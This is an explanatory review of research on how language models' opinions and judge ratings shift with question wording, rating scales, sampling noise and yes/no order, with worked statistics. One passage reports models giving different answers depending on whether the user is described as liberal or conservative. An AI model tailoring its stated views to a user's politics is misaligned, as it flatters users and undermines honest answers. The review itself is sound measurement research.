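# How language models' answers to subjective questions change with the wording and the rating scale

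## What a model's rating is and how its consistency is measured

A subjective question is one with no agreed right answer, such as whether a law is just or how well an essay reads. Researchers put such questions to large language models (LLMs) mainly to find out what views a model expresses or to grade texts and other models' answers cheaply. A model used as a grader is called an LLM judge. In both cases, researchers assume that the answer depends on the matter in question, but it often also depends on the question's wording, answer options, scale and instructions for answering.

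Suppose a researcher asks a model how far it agrees that assisted dying should be legal, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and it answers 6. Asked the same question on a scale from 0 to 100, it answers 80. These answers conflict, because only the number of steps on the scale changed, so the second answer should have been near 60. The researcher then asks, again from 0 to 10, how far the model agrees that a doctor should be free to help a dying patient in severe pain who has repeatedly asked to die, and it answers 9. This doesn't conflict with either earlier answer, because many people who are lukewarm about legalisation in general would support it in this narrow case.

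In real questionnaires, it can be unclear whether two wordings ask the same question. In a survey of people, *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* (2016) compared a wording based on the concept with one based on the context. On assisted dying for chronic disease, the mean score was 2.84 with the concept wording and 3.67 with the context wording. The context may have made the same case more vivid, in which case the wording changed the answer when it should not have, or it may have narrowed the case, so that the two groups answered different questions. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Every measurement of inconsistency therefore depends on the researcher's prior judgement that two forms of a question ask the same thing.

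### From probabilities to a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. For the next position in a text it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Users can often set the temperature $T$. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower value shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at $T = 0$, by convention, the software always picks the most likely one.

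Suppose the prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 10, and the model gives a probability of 0.05 to the token "5", 0.35 to "6", 0.40 to "7" and 0.20 to "8". Software that takes the most likely token reports 7 every time. Software that samples reports 7 in 40% of runs and 6 in 35%, and two runs agree only about a third of the time. The probability-weighted mean is 6.75. If a trivial change of wording moves 0.05 of probability from "7" to "6", the mean falls only to 6.70, but the most likely token changes from "7" to "6". Some apparent changes of opinion are therefore small shifts in probability between two almost equally likely ratings.

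The choice of readout can affect how well a model's judgments match human preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as judges, and checked their verdicts on pairs of answers against human preferences. The mean of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain part of this difference. On a 1–9 scale, the most likely scores from Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of the pairs in one benchmark, which hid slight preferences.

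When Wang and colleagues had the judge write an explanation before scoring, the distribution narrowed. GPT-4o's standard deviation on that benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model having already committed to one line of reasoning. If so, another run may produce different reasoning and a sharp peak on "5" where the first run had an equally sharp peak on "7". A sharp peak after a paragraph of reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a rating is stable, and only repeated runs would show whether it is.

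### How much a rating varies when nothing changes

Variation between repeated answers to an identical prompt is sampling noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured it by running three open-weight judges three times each on the same material, with the same prompts and settings and a temperature of 0.6. They scored each judge's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, which sets the observed disagreement $D_o$ against the disagreement $D_e$ that chance would produce:

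$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Identical runs score 1, chance-level agreement scores 0, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. The table also shows how accurately the judges matched human labels on SummaC, a benchmark for testing whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy (%), single run | Accuracy (%), sampling off | Accuracy (%), majority of three |
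|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

SummaC questions have right answers. In MT-Bench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. This is much closer to a subjective question, and all three judges were less stable on it. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the gap at most suggests that judges are less stable on subjective questions. SummEval allows a cleaner comparison because the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four separate properties. DeepSeek's and Qwen's ratings agreed well across runs on coherence and factual consistency, but very poorly on fluency.

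Turning sampling off, the obvious remedy for noisy ratings, hides the noise without removing the near-ties that cause it. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it lowers accuracy, but the losses in the table are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. The gain from a majority vote, 1.2 to 2.5 points, is better supported. All three judges are now old and the study included no proprietary model, so its figures should not be applied to current systems.

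Even at a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that servers process each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the contents of the batch slightly change the computed scores. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The most likely ratings for a subjective question will often have probabilities in that middle range. The effect is modest for questions with right answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same wording, always choosing the most likely token, differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases.

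### Separating noise from form effects

A form effect is a change in the answer caused by a change of form that should not matter. To detect one, a researcher must know how much the answers vary when the form stays the same. With only one answer to each of two wordings, a one-point difference may be noise, a form effect or both. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traced 10–34% of the variance in output on creative tasks to variation within the model. A researcher who takes only one sample per prompt wrongly attributes that share to the prompts or the choice of model.

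Wording does add something beyond noise, at least where answers can be right or wrong: under identical sampling, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found more disagreement between two equivalent wordings than between two samples of one wording. For disputed questions, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both sources together. They put ten questions from international values surveys, on matters such as abortion, national pride and trust, to 12 models, most of them small and open-weight but including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model and question they computed

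$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation over ten repeats of one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ the standard deviation over 30 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question), and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ the spread of average answers between models. Above 1, a single reading cannot reliably tell a model from the average of the group. That happened in 49 of 117 valid cases.

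Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if they are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. Some of their other noise figures are too low. Anthropic's interface offers no way to set a random seed, so they used zero as Claude Sonnet 4.6's sampling noise on every question. Those zeros stand in for a missing measurement and are not evidence that the model is stable. They handled refusals more carefully. Llama-3.1-8B declined the questions on abortion and homosexuality under every wording, and they left its consistency on those questions undefined because a model that never answers would otherwise count as perfectly consistent.

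### Stances, evaluations and kinds of scale

A model's stance is the position its answers show on a topic such as abortion or assisted dying, once form effects are balanced out. An evaluation is a judgement of the quality or degree of something, such as a summary's fluency. An evaluation usually covers many items on one scale, so a researcher can check whether the items keep their order and the distances between them when the form changes. A single stance question yields one answer per form, so a researcher can examine only how often the answers change and how widely they scatter.

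The two measures can give quite different impressions of consistency. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer on the justifiability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 other prompt versions, but the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were only a point or two.

The meaning of a distance between two answers depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its values. The usual example is a Likert scale, whose answers typically run from strong disagreement to strong agreement. "Agree" is above "neutral", but the step between them may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful, so 20 cases of a disease per 1,000 people a year is twice as many as 10.

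When a prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 10 without stating a unit, nothing makes the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 8 to 9. Researchers still routinely average such ratings as if the steps were equal. Converting a 6 out of 10 into an expected 60 out of 100, as in the assisted-dying example, makes the same assumption. If the ratings are taken to show only the order of several items, then only a change in that order is a contradiction. A shift of all the ratings is also a contradiction once the scale has a stated unit, such as cases per 1,000 people.

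### Correlation and absolute agreement

Suppose a model scores five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a 0–10 scale, and then 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a 0–100 scale. Dividing each score by the top of its scale gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the first set, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the second. The order of the items and the gaps between them are the same, but every score is 0.3 higher in the second set.

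The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The formula subtracts each set's own mean, so a constant shift drops out, and here $r = 1$. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in its absolute-agreement version, keeps the shift in. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it for this reason when they compare a model's scores across scales, and they find that agreement drops on the more subjective benchmarks. The version for a single rater is

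$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{error}}}{M_{\text{items}} + \frac{k}{n}\,(M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{error}}) + (k-1)\,M_{\text{error}}}$$

with $n$ items and $k$ raters. In this use the "raters" are the two scales, so $k = 2$ and $n = 5$. The three mean squares, written $M$, come from an analysis of variance, which divides the variation among all ten scores into a part due to items, a part due to raters and a remainder:

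- Items: the five item averages are 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 0.45 add up to 0.10. Multiplying by two raters and dividing by four degrees of freedom gives $M_{\text{items}} = 0.05$.
- Raters: the two scale averages are 0.3 and 0.6, each 0.15 from the overall mean. The squares add up to 0.045, and multiplying by five items, with one degree of freedom, gives $M_{\text{raters}} = 0.225$.
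- Error: the shift is exactly the same for every item, so nothing remains and $M_{\text{error}} = 0$.

The ICC is then $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.225) = 0.05/0.14$, or about 0.36.

Which figure matters depends on how the ratings are used. The perfect correlation is enough for picking the best of the five items. But a rule that accepts anything above the midpoint would accept none of them on the 0–10 scale and three on the 0–100 scale.

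The ICC also falls when the items differ little from one another. If the shift in the example is reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, the ICC rises to 0.83. If the shift stays at 0.1 but neighbouring items differ by 0.025 instead of 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.24, although no rating has moved any further between the scales. Li and colleagues' comparison of six models with 12 graduate students on a 0–5 scale shows a similar pattern. The average gap between the human and model means was about 10% of the scale for both SummEval and STS-B, a benchmark of sentence similarity, but the ICC was 0.58 for SummEval and 0.91 for STS-B. Because a low ICC can come from items of nearly equal quality, it should be reported with the average gap.

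### The questionnaire's share in an answer

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) collected experiments in which randomly chosen halves of a sample answered different forms of one question. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) repeated two of them. When Americans were asked in 1974 to agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, 47.0% agreed. When the question offered "equally suited" and "women are better suited" as alternatives, 33.1% chose men. Neither figure is obviously the true level of the belief.

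*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) explains how someone with a stable attitude can still give different answers. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs, forms a judgement from them and then fits the judgement to one of the available answers. The respondent retrieves only a sample of their beliefs, weighted towards those that come to mind most easily, so an earlier question can change the result. On this account, a recorded answer depends on both the respondent and the questionnaire. *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) expands the account and includes a chapter on the last step, fitting a judgement to a survey answer.

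We can apply that conclusion to language models without assuming that they go through the same four stages. Whether models are more sensitive to form than people are is a separate, empirical question. When Schuman and Scott compared the 1974 survey results with those of 1982, agreement had fallen by about nine points on both forms, so either form would have shown the same trend if used in both years. That reassurance does not carry over easily to models, which can differ widely in how much they respond to the same change. Nguyen and Ahmad placed each model on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and changed the tone of the system prompt from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between countries on the map, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. When models differ this much, a change of tone can make two of them swap positions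 on the map, even if a researcher gives both exactly the same prompt each time.

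## Rewording the question

A rewording can be as slight as a typing error, or it can bring in a claim that the original question did not contain. Here are five changes to the question "Should assisted dying be legal?", beginning with the one that alters it least:

- Typing error: "Shuold assisted dying be legal?"
- Synonym: "Should assisted dying be lawful?"
- Full paraphrase: "In your view, ought the law to permit assisted dying?"
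- Loaded term: "Should assisted suicide be legal?"
- Built-in premise: "Since many terminally ill patients die in pain, should assisted dying be legal?"

At some point in this list, the reworded question is no longer the same question. A strict test for factual material is truth-conditional equivalence, which means that the old and new sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which reworded three benchmarks for 23 models, made only changes that met this test. Questions about what ought to be done need a looser test, which is whether someone with settled views who understood both wordings could sensibly answer yes to one and no to the other. If so, the wordings are two different questions, and a model that answers them differently has not contradicted itself.

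Typing errors and synonyms nearly always pass this test. An added premise usually fails it, because it supplies a reason that the original question left out, and that reason may change people's minds. Loaded terms are harder to judge. "Assisted suicide" and "assisted dying" can name the same practice, but calling it suicide implies a judgement that some supporters of legalisation reject.

A full paraphrase can change a question's meaning even when the two versions look equivalent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reviewed 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed three. In one rejected pair, one question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other was whether it is the government's responsibility to offer one. These questions differ because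 someone can favour the policy without thinking the government has a duty to adopt it.

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) was less strict. Its sample question asks whether higher education should be free, and one paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Free tuition still leaves rent and food to pay for, so a person could answer the two differently. Only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases, and some of the inconsistency they report may be reasonable answers to different questions. *Say It Another Way* (2025) used a tighter method. It generated rewordings from a fixed taxonomy of minimal linguistic changes and had people check them, and it still found that subtle changes altered models' answers to questions about stereotypes.

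### Typing errors and synonyms

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, changed the instructions for tasks such as rating how offensive a text is. Five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, gave 100 sampled answers to each version. The researchers then compared the distribution of answers $P$ under the original instruction with the distribution $Q$ under the new one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

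$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\frac12\sum_c Q_c\log\frac{Q_c}{M_c},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $c$. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

On the offensiveness task, typing errors in the task description produced scores of 0.03 to 0.11, and replacing the verb "rate" with a synonym produced scores of 0.03 to 0.10. Sampling noise accounts for part of these scores. Typing errors in the answer labels had a larger effect, up to 0.27, possibly because the model has to produce one of those labels. Llama-3.3-70B was the most stable of the five models, averaging 0.06 over all the changes that the researchers had expected to be harmless, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for the others.

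These shifts in the distribution are small, and most of them would not change the most likely answer. Replacing a word with its opposite is riskier. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) found that models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms in yes-or-no questions.

### Full paraphrases

Moore, Deshpande and Yang used GPT-4 to write questions about controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, and to reword and translate each one. The dataset has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting every paraphrase and translation. Without the translations, it has 3,793 wordings on 180 topics, or roughly 760 separate questions at five wordings each.

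For each wording, they recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the answers supporting and opposing the topic. They then found the centroid, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of these, and used the average distance from it as the inconsistency score. With two possible answers, the score is at most about 0.46, which a model reaches if half the wordings make it certain to support the topic and half make it certain to oppose it. The centroid is then an even split, and each wording's distribution diverges from it by 0.216 (using natural logarithms), the square root of which is 0.46. The published scores therefore appear to be square roots of the divergence.

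By this measure, models with at least 34 billion parameters, among them Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were relatively consistent across both paraphrases and translations. Moore and colleagues also tested 165 people on controversial American topics; 81 answered every paraphrase of a question, and 84 answered several related questions on one topic. The large models were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, for example, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. Some of the variation across related questions is legitimate for both people and models, because someone may think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

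The scoring favours the models in this comparison because each answer a person gives counts as a probability of 1. If a model's probability of support is 0.55 under half the wordings and 0.45 under the other half, its most likely answer flips, but its score is only about 0.035. A person who flips just as often scores 0.46. One difference in procedure favours the people, who saw all the paraphrases in one survey and could remember their earlier answers.

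Controversial topics produced less consistent answers. Llama 3's inconsistency score on related questions was about 0.4 for euthanasia and 0 for women's rights, and it was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics overall. For GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. One plausible reason is that a model's probabilities are closer to the middle on disputed topics, so a small shift can change the answer. The mix of questions could also explain some of the gap. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said yes would look almost perfectly consistent on national parks and erratic on euthanasia. This matters less for paraphrases of a single question, because "yes" normally means the same thing in each.

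Alhetelah and Ahmad put 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, to five models at a temperature of zero and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. Their main measure is the share of paraphrases that receive their question's majority answer. The best models, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored about 91%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 90%. A score of 90% means that, on average, one paraphrase for every two questions gets a different answer from the majority.

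They also computed Cohen's kappa between the answers to the original questions and the answers to the paraphrases:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three models just named, but only 0.31 for Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alhetelah and Ahmad take the low values as a sign of greater sensitivity to wording, but they could also arise if a model gives mostly the same answer to every question. If a model answers yes half the time and its answers match in 90% of cases, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If it answers yes 92% of the time, with the same 90% agreement, $p_e$ rises to 0.85 and kappa falls to 0.32. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as each other on 92.9% of prompts, as one would expect if both answered yes to nearly everything. Alhetelah and Ahmad also conclude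 that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size, but there is little evidence for this because the sizes of four of the five models are not public.

A third study, *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured random variation separately from the effect of wording. It tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of questions. The first asked the model to rate how similar it was to the people in 40 short portraits, on a six-point scale, and the second consisted of 1,613 dilemmas with two options. The study ran every prompt ten times, then did the same with paraphrases and with spelling errors. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once in ten identical runs on all 40 portraits.

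Mistral-7B, by contrast, never changed its answer to a portrait when the prompt stayed the same, but it kept its original answer in only 20.5% of cases after minor changes to the prompt. Picking at random from six options would match 17% of the time. An exact match is a strict criterion on a six-point scale, because even a one-point move counts as a change. Still, a model can clearly give the same answer every time to an identical prompt and depend heavily on the prompt's form. All four models were generally more consistent on the dilemmas, and Du and colleagues think this is partly because the dilemmas have fewer options.

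*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines prompt phrasing separately from the settings that control how a model generates text. The test consists of 62 political statements and converts the answers into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the statements under ten instructions taken from the "Spinning Arrow" study by Röttger and colleagues. Only the instruction varied, for instance from "Choose one of the following options" to "State your opinion on the following proposition".

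Each instruction was tested with two values for each of three settings: temperature, top-k (how many of the most likely tokens the model samples from) and the number of beams (how many candidate continuations it develops in parallel). An analysis of variance gave an $F$ statistic for each factor, which is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. An $F$ near or below 1 is no evidence of an effect. For temperature and top-k, $F$ was below 1 for every model on both the economic and social scores. For the instruction, $F$ on the economic score was 102 for Gemma, 35 for Llama 3, 20 for Mistral and 3.4 for Falcon, all statistically significant. On the social score, the instruction had a significant effect only for Gemma. The number of beams affected Falcon's scores and, according to the results table, Llama 3's social score, though the paper's text mentions only Falcon.

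The models' answers could still contain sampling noise even though temperature had no effect on the scores. A higher temperature makes individual answers vary more around much the same average, and totaling the answers to 62 statements smooths out that variation. The $F$ values also don't show how many points the scores moved, because a tiny difference between instructions produces a large $F$ if a model's scores hardly vary under the same instruction.

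The four studies therefore used four different yardsticks:

| Study | Models | What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Mainly 34B and larger, GPT-4o | Paraphrases, translations | Distance between answer probabilities | As consistent as people, or more so |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Five, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five paraphrases per question | Share matching the majority; kappa | About 90% for the best three; kappa 0.31–0.67 |
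| Du and colleagues | Four of 7–9B | Paraphrases, spelling errors, options | Exact match with the original answer | 20.5% for Mistral-7B on a six-point scale |
| Kamal and colleagues | Four of 4–8B | Ten instructions | Significance of differences in total score | Significant on the economic score for all four |

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from how they judge consistency and how many answer options they offer. Moore and colleagues called models consistent because they were at least as consistent as people, while Kamal and colleagues called phrasing influential because its effect was statistically detectable. Both findings can be true of the same model. A slight shift in a model's preference will often leave its answer to a yes-or-no question unchanged but change its answer on a six-point scale.

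Scoring can also add inconsistency. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the measured sensitivity to rigid answer matching, which marked correct answers as wrong when the model phrased them unexpectedly. Most of their benchmarks used questions with right answers, so the finding applies to opinion questions only where researchers extract answers in a similarly rigid way.

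The choice of models probably explains much of the rest. The poorest results come from models below 10 billion parameters, and Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce the problem, though they did not test size systematically. More recent evidence fits this. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) averaged Political Compass results over 300 test configurations and found the larger instruction-tuned models mostly in the libertarian-left quadrant. Models that reacted to the format instead of the content ended up near the centre. A lean that persists across 300 configurations is better evidence of a stance than any single score, but because it is an average over many statements, it guarantees little about a model's answer to any one of them.

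### Loaded terms and built-in premises

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested politically charged wording on ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They covered ten topics across the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, in 23 combinations of topic and country. To test loaded terms, they wrote each question twice and changed only the contested words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores closer to the side labelled "pro". They then subtracted the score for the anti-side wording from the score for the pro-side wording.

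| Models | Shift, multiple choice | Shift, free text | Pairs that changed sides, multiple choice | Pairs that changed sides, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 7.3% | 1.2% |

All ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Noise would not push them all in the same direction, and multiple-choice answers were mostly stable over five runs. The closed models' rate was low overall but varied widely between models. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The open-weight models' free-text rate is less certain, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model scored the texts. The shift also varied by topic, averaging 1.10 points on Gaza, 1.01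 on gun control and 0.28 on immigration.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms are not strict synonyms, so a model may be justified in giving a slightly stronger or weaker answer when the term changes. Switching between support and opposition is much harder to justify when both versions ask about the same policy for the same people.

Premises had a larger effect than loaded terms, 1.14 points on average against 0.74, but the premise figure is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated their agreement with two independently written statements, and the researchers reversed the scores for the anti-side statement. Suppose one statement stresses what immigrants contribute to economic growth and the other stresses the pressure they put on public services. If a model answers 4 ("agree") to both, its scores are 4 and, after reversal, 2. That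 counts as a two-point shift, although someone can consistently believe both statements. A general habit of agreeing would produce the same result. In the free-text version, the premise was part of the question and the effects ranged from 0.70 to 2.21 points, but there too a model may have been responding to the new consideration.

The researchers also compared the loaded versions with more neutral questions from national election surveys. Averaged over terms and premises, pro-side wording raised the score by 0.74 points, while anti-side wording lowered it by only 0.23. In these data, averaging the answers to the two loaded versions would therefore not match the answer to the neutral wording, but would give a score about a quarter of a point higher.

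It is unclear why charged words have this effect. A model may have learned from its training text that certain terms often appear alongside certain positions. It may also treat the wording as a clue to what the user thinks. In another part of the experiment, the question stayed the same and the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. The answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, so these models adapt to a user's stated politics. The experiment did not test whether they also infer a user's politics from a single phrase.

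### Whether people are as sensitive

Kamal and colleagues say that people give the same answers whether the prompt is "answer this question" or "state your opinion", but they did not test this on people. Survey experiments have found that other changes to a question's form do change people's answers. A better question is whether the same changes affect both people and models.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans. Some pairs contained changes known to shift human answers, such as inviting agreement or reversing the order of the options. Others contained misspellings, which do not affect people's answers according to earlier research. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation each answered every question 50 times.

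None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five of the wording changes that affect people's answers, and all of them responded significantly to misspellings. Further training on human feedback made the mismatch worse. Llama 2's chat versions, which had this training, were generally less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that affect people. Where misspellings affected both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 comparisons, and 81% larger on average. Some of the misspellings put the inner letters of every longer word in random order ("sluhod be aewolld"). Practised readers can often still recognise such words, but a model receives an unfamiliar series of tokens.

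Tjuatja and colleagues took their data on human responses from earlier studies, and not all of their question pairs are equivalent. In one pair, the first version asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited if citizens don't meet some requirements, and the second asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Someone who thinks voting is a right that a court may withdraw for electoral fraud could say no to both. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are several generations old.

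Li, Papay and Klinger gave people and models the same variations. Ten people rated each text under each of ten instructions, on two tasks, and each person saw only one instruction per task. The average divergence from the original instruction was higher for people (0.32) than for the five models (0.22), but most of the human figure is probably noise. With only ten answers per text, and different people answering under each instruction, scores of about 0.3 arise even when the wording has no detectable effect. For example, inserting "or" before the last answer label gave 0.31 and 0.32 for people on the two tasks, although neither change was statistically significant. Models responded much more unevenly to the different changes, with a standard deviation across instructions of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for people.

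Eight of the 18 human comparisons were significant. Replacing the answer labels changed people's answers on both tasks, as it did the models'. Adding "be careful" to the instruction for classifying emotions changed people's answers but hardly affected the models'. The paper concludes that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models, but its tests support this only in part, because reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings and typing errors in the labels significantly changed their emotion ratings. The tests also treat all answers as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts, so chance differences between groups of people can look like effects of the instruction.

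Nobody saw two versions of the same task, so this experiment cannot show whether an individual would have changed their answer. Moore and colleagues did give the same person several wordings, and the large models performed well in that comparison.

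## Yes-or-no questions and the order of the options

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Should assisted dying be legal? Answer yes or no", and it answers "yes". The answer may reflect a stance in favour of legalisation, but a model with no stance on assisted dying could also answer "yes" for other reasons. It might lean towards affirmative answers whatever the question asks, the word "yes" may be a likelier token than "no", or the model might lean towards the option printed first.

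The usual check is to ask whether assisted dying should be legal, and then whether it should be illegal. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself, but the check doesn't show whether it tends to agree, favors the word "yes" or favors the first option, because "yes" is both the agreeing answer and the first option each time.

### What a flipped question measures

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses prompts that separate these causes. The study covers 1.35 million prompts and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, or 23 configurations counting different reasoning settings separately. Each of its 20 moral dilemmas offers a choice between an action with better overall consequences and one that follows a moral rule. Two dilemmas about a vet drew many refusals, so the main results use the other 18.

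The basic pair of prompts differs by one word. One asks whether the model approves of the course with the better consequences, and the other asks whether it opposes that course. Let $p_+$ be the share of runs in which the model sides with the course when "yes" is the supporting answer, and $p_-$ the share when "no" is the supporting answer. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ is the stance, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour), and $b$ is the bias from the question's form, positive towards "yes" and negative towards "no".

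For example, a model with $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.4$ answers "yes, I approve" in 90% of runs but also "yes, I oppose" in 60%. Its stance is $z = 0.9 + 0.4 - 1 = 0.3$, which is mild support, and the pull is $b = 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. A researcher who used only the "approve" version would report overwhelming support. On the same −1 to +1 axis as $z$, the two versions give readings of 0.8 and −0.2, so $z$ is their average and $b$ is the distance from that average to either reading.

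### Separating the word from its position

To find out whether a pull comes from the word or from its place in the prompt, Huang also reversed the printed order, so that half the prompts asked for "no or yes". If $b_1$ is the pull with "yes" printed first and $b_2$ the pull with "no" printed first, then

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_1+b_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_1-b_2}{2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a pull of −0.91 in the usual order. On average, then, it answered "no" at least 91% of the time when asked whether it approved, and at least 91% of the time when asked whether it opposed. The pull splits into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the option printed last:

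$$-0.91 = -0.70 - 0.21$$

With "no" printed first, the position term changes sign and the pull is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Reversing the order therefore removes less than half of the pull. These figures are limited by missing data, since only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of matched prompts had a readable answer to every prompt. The usable sets do cover all 18 dilemmas.

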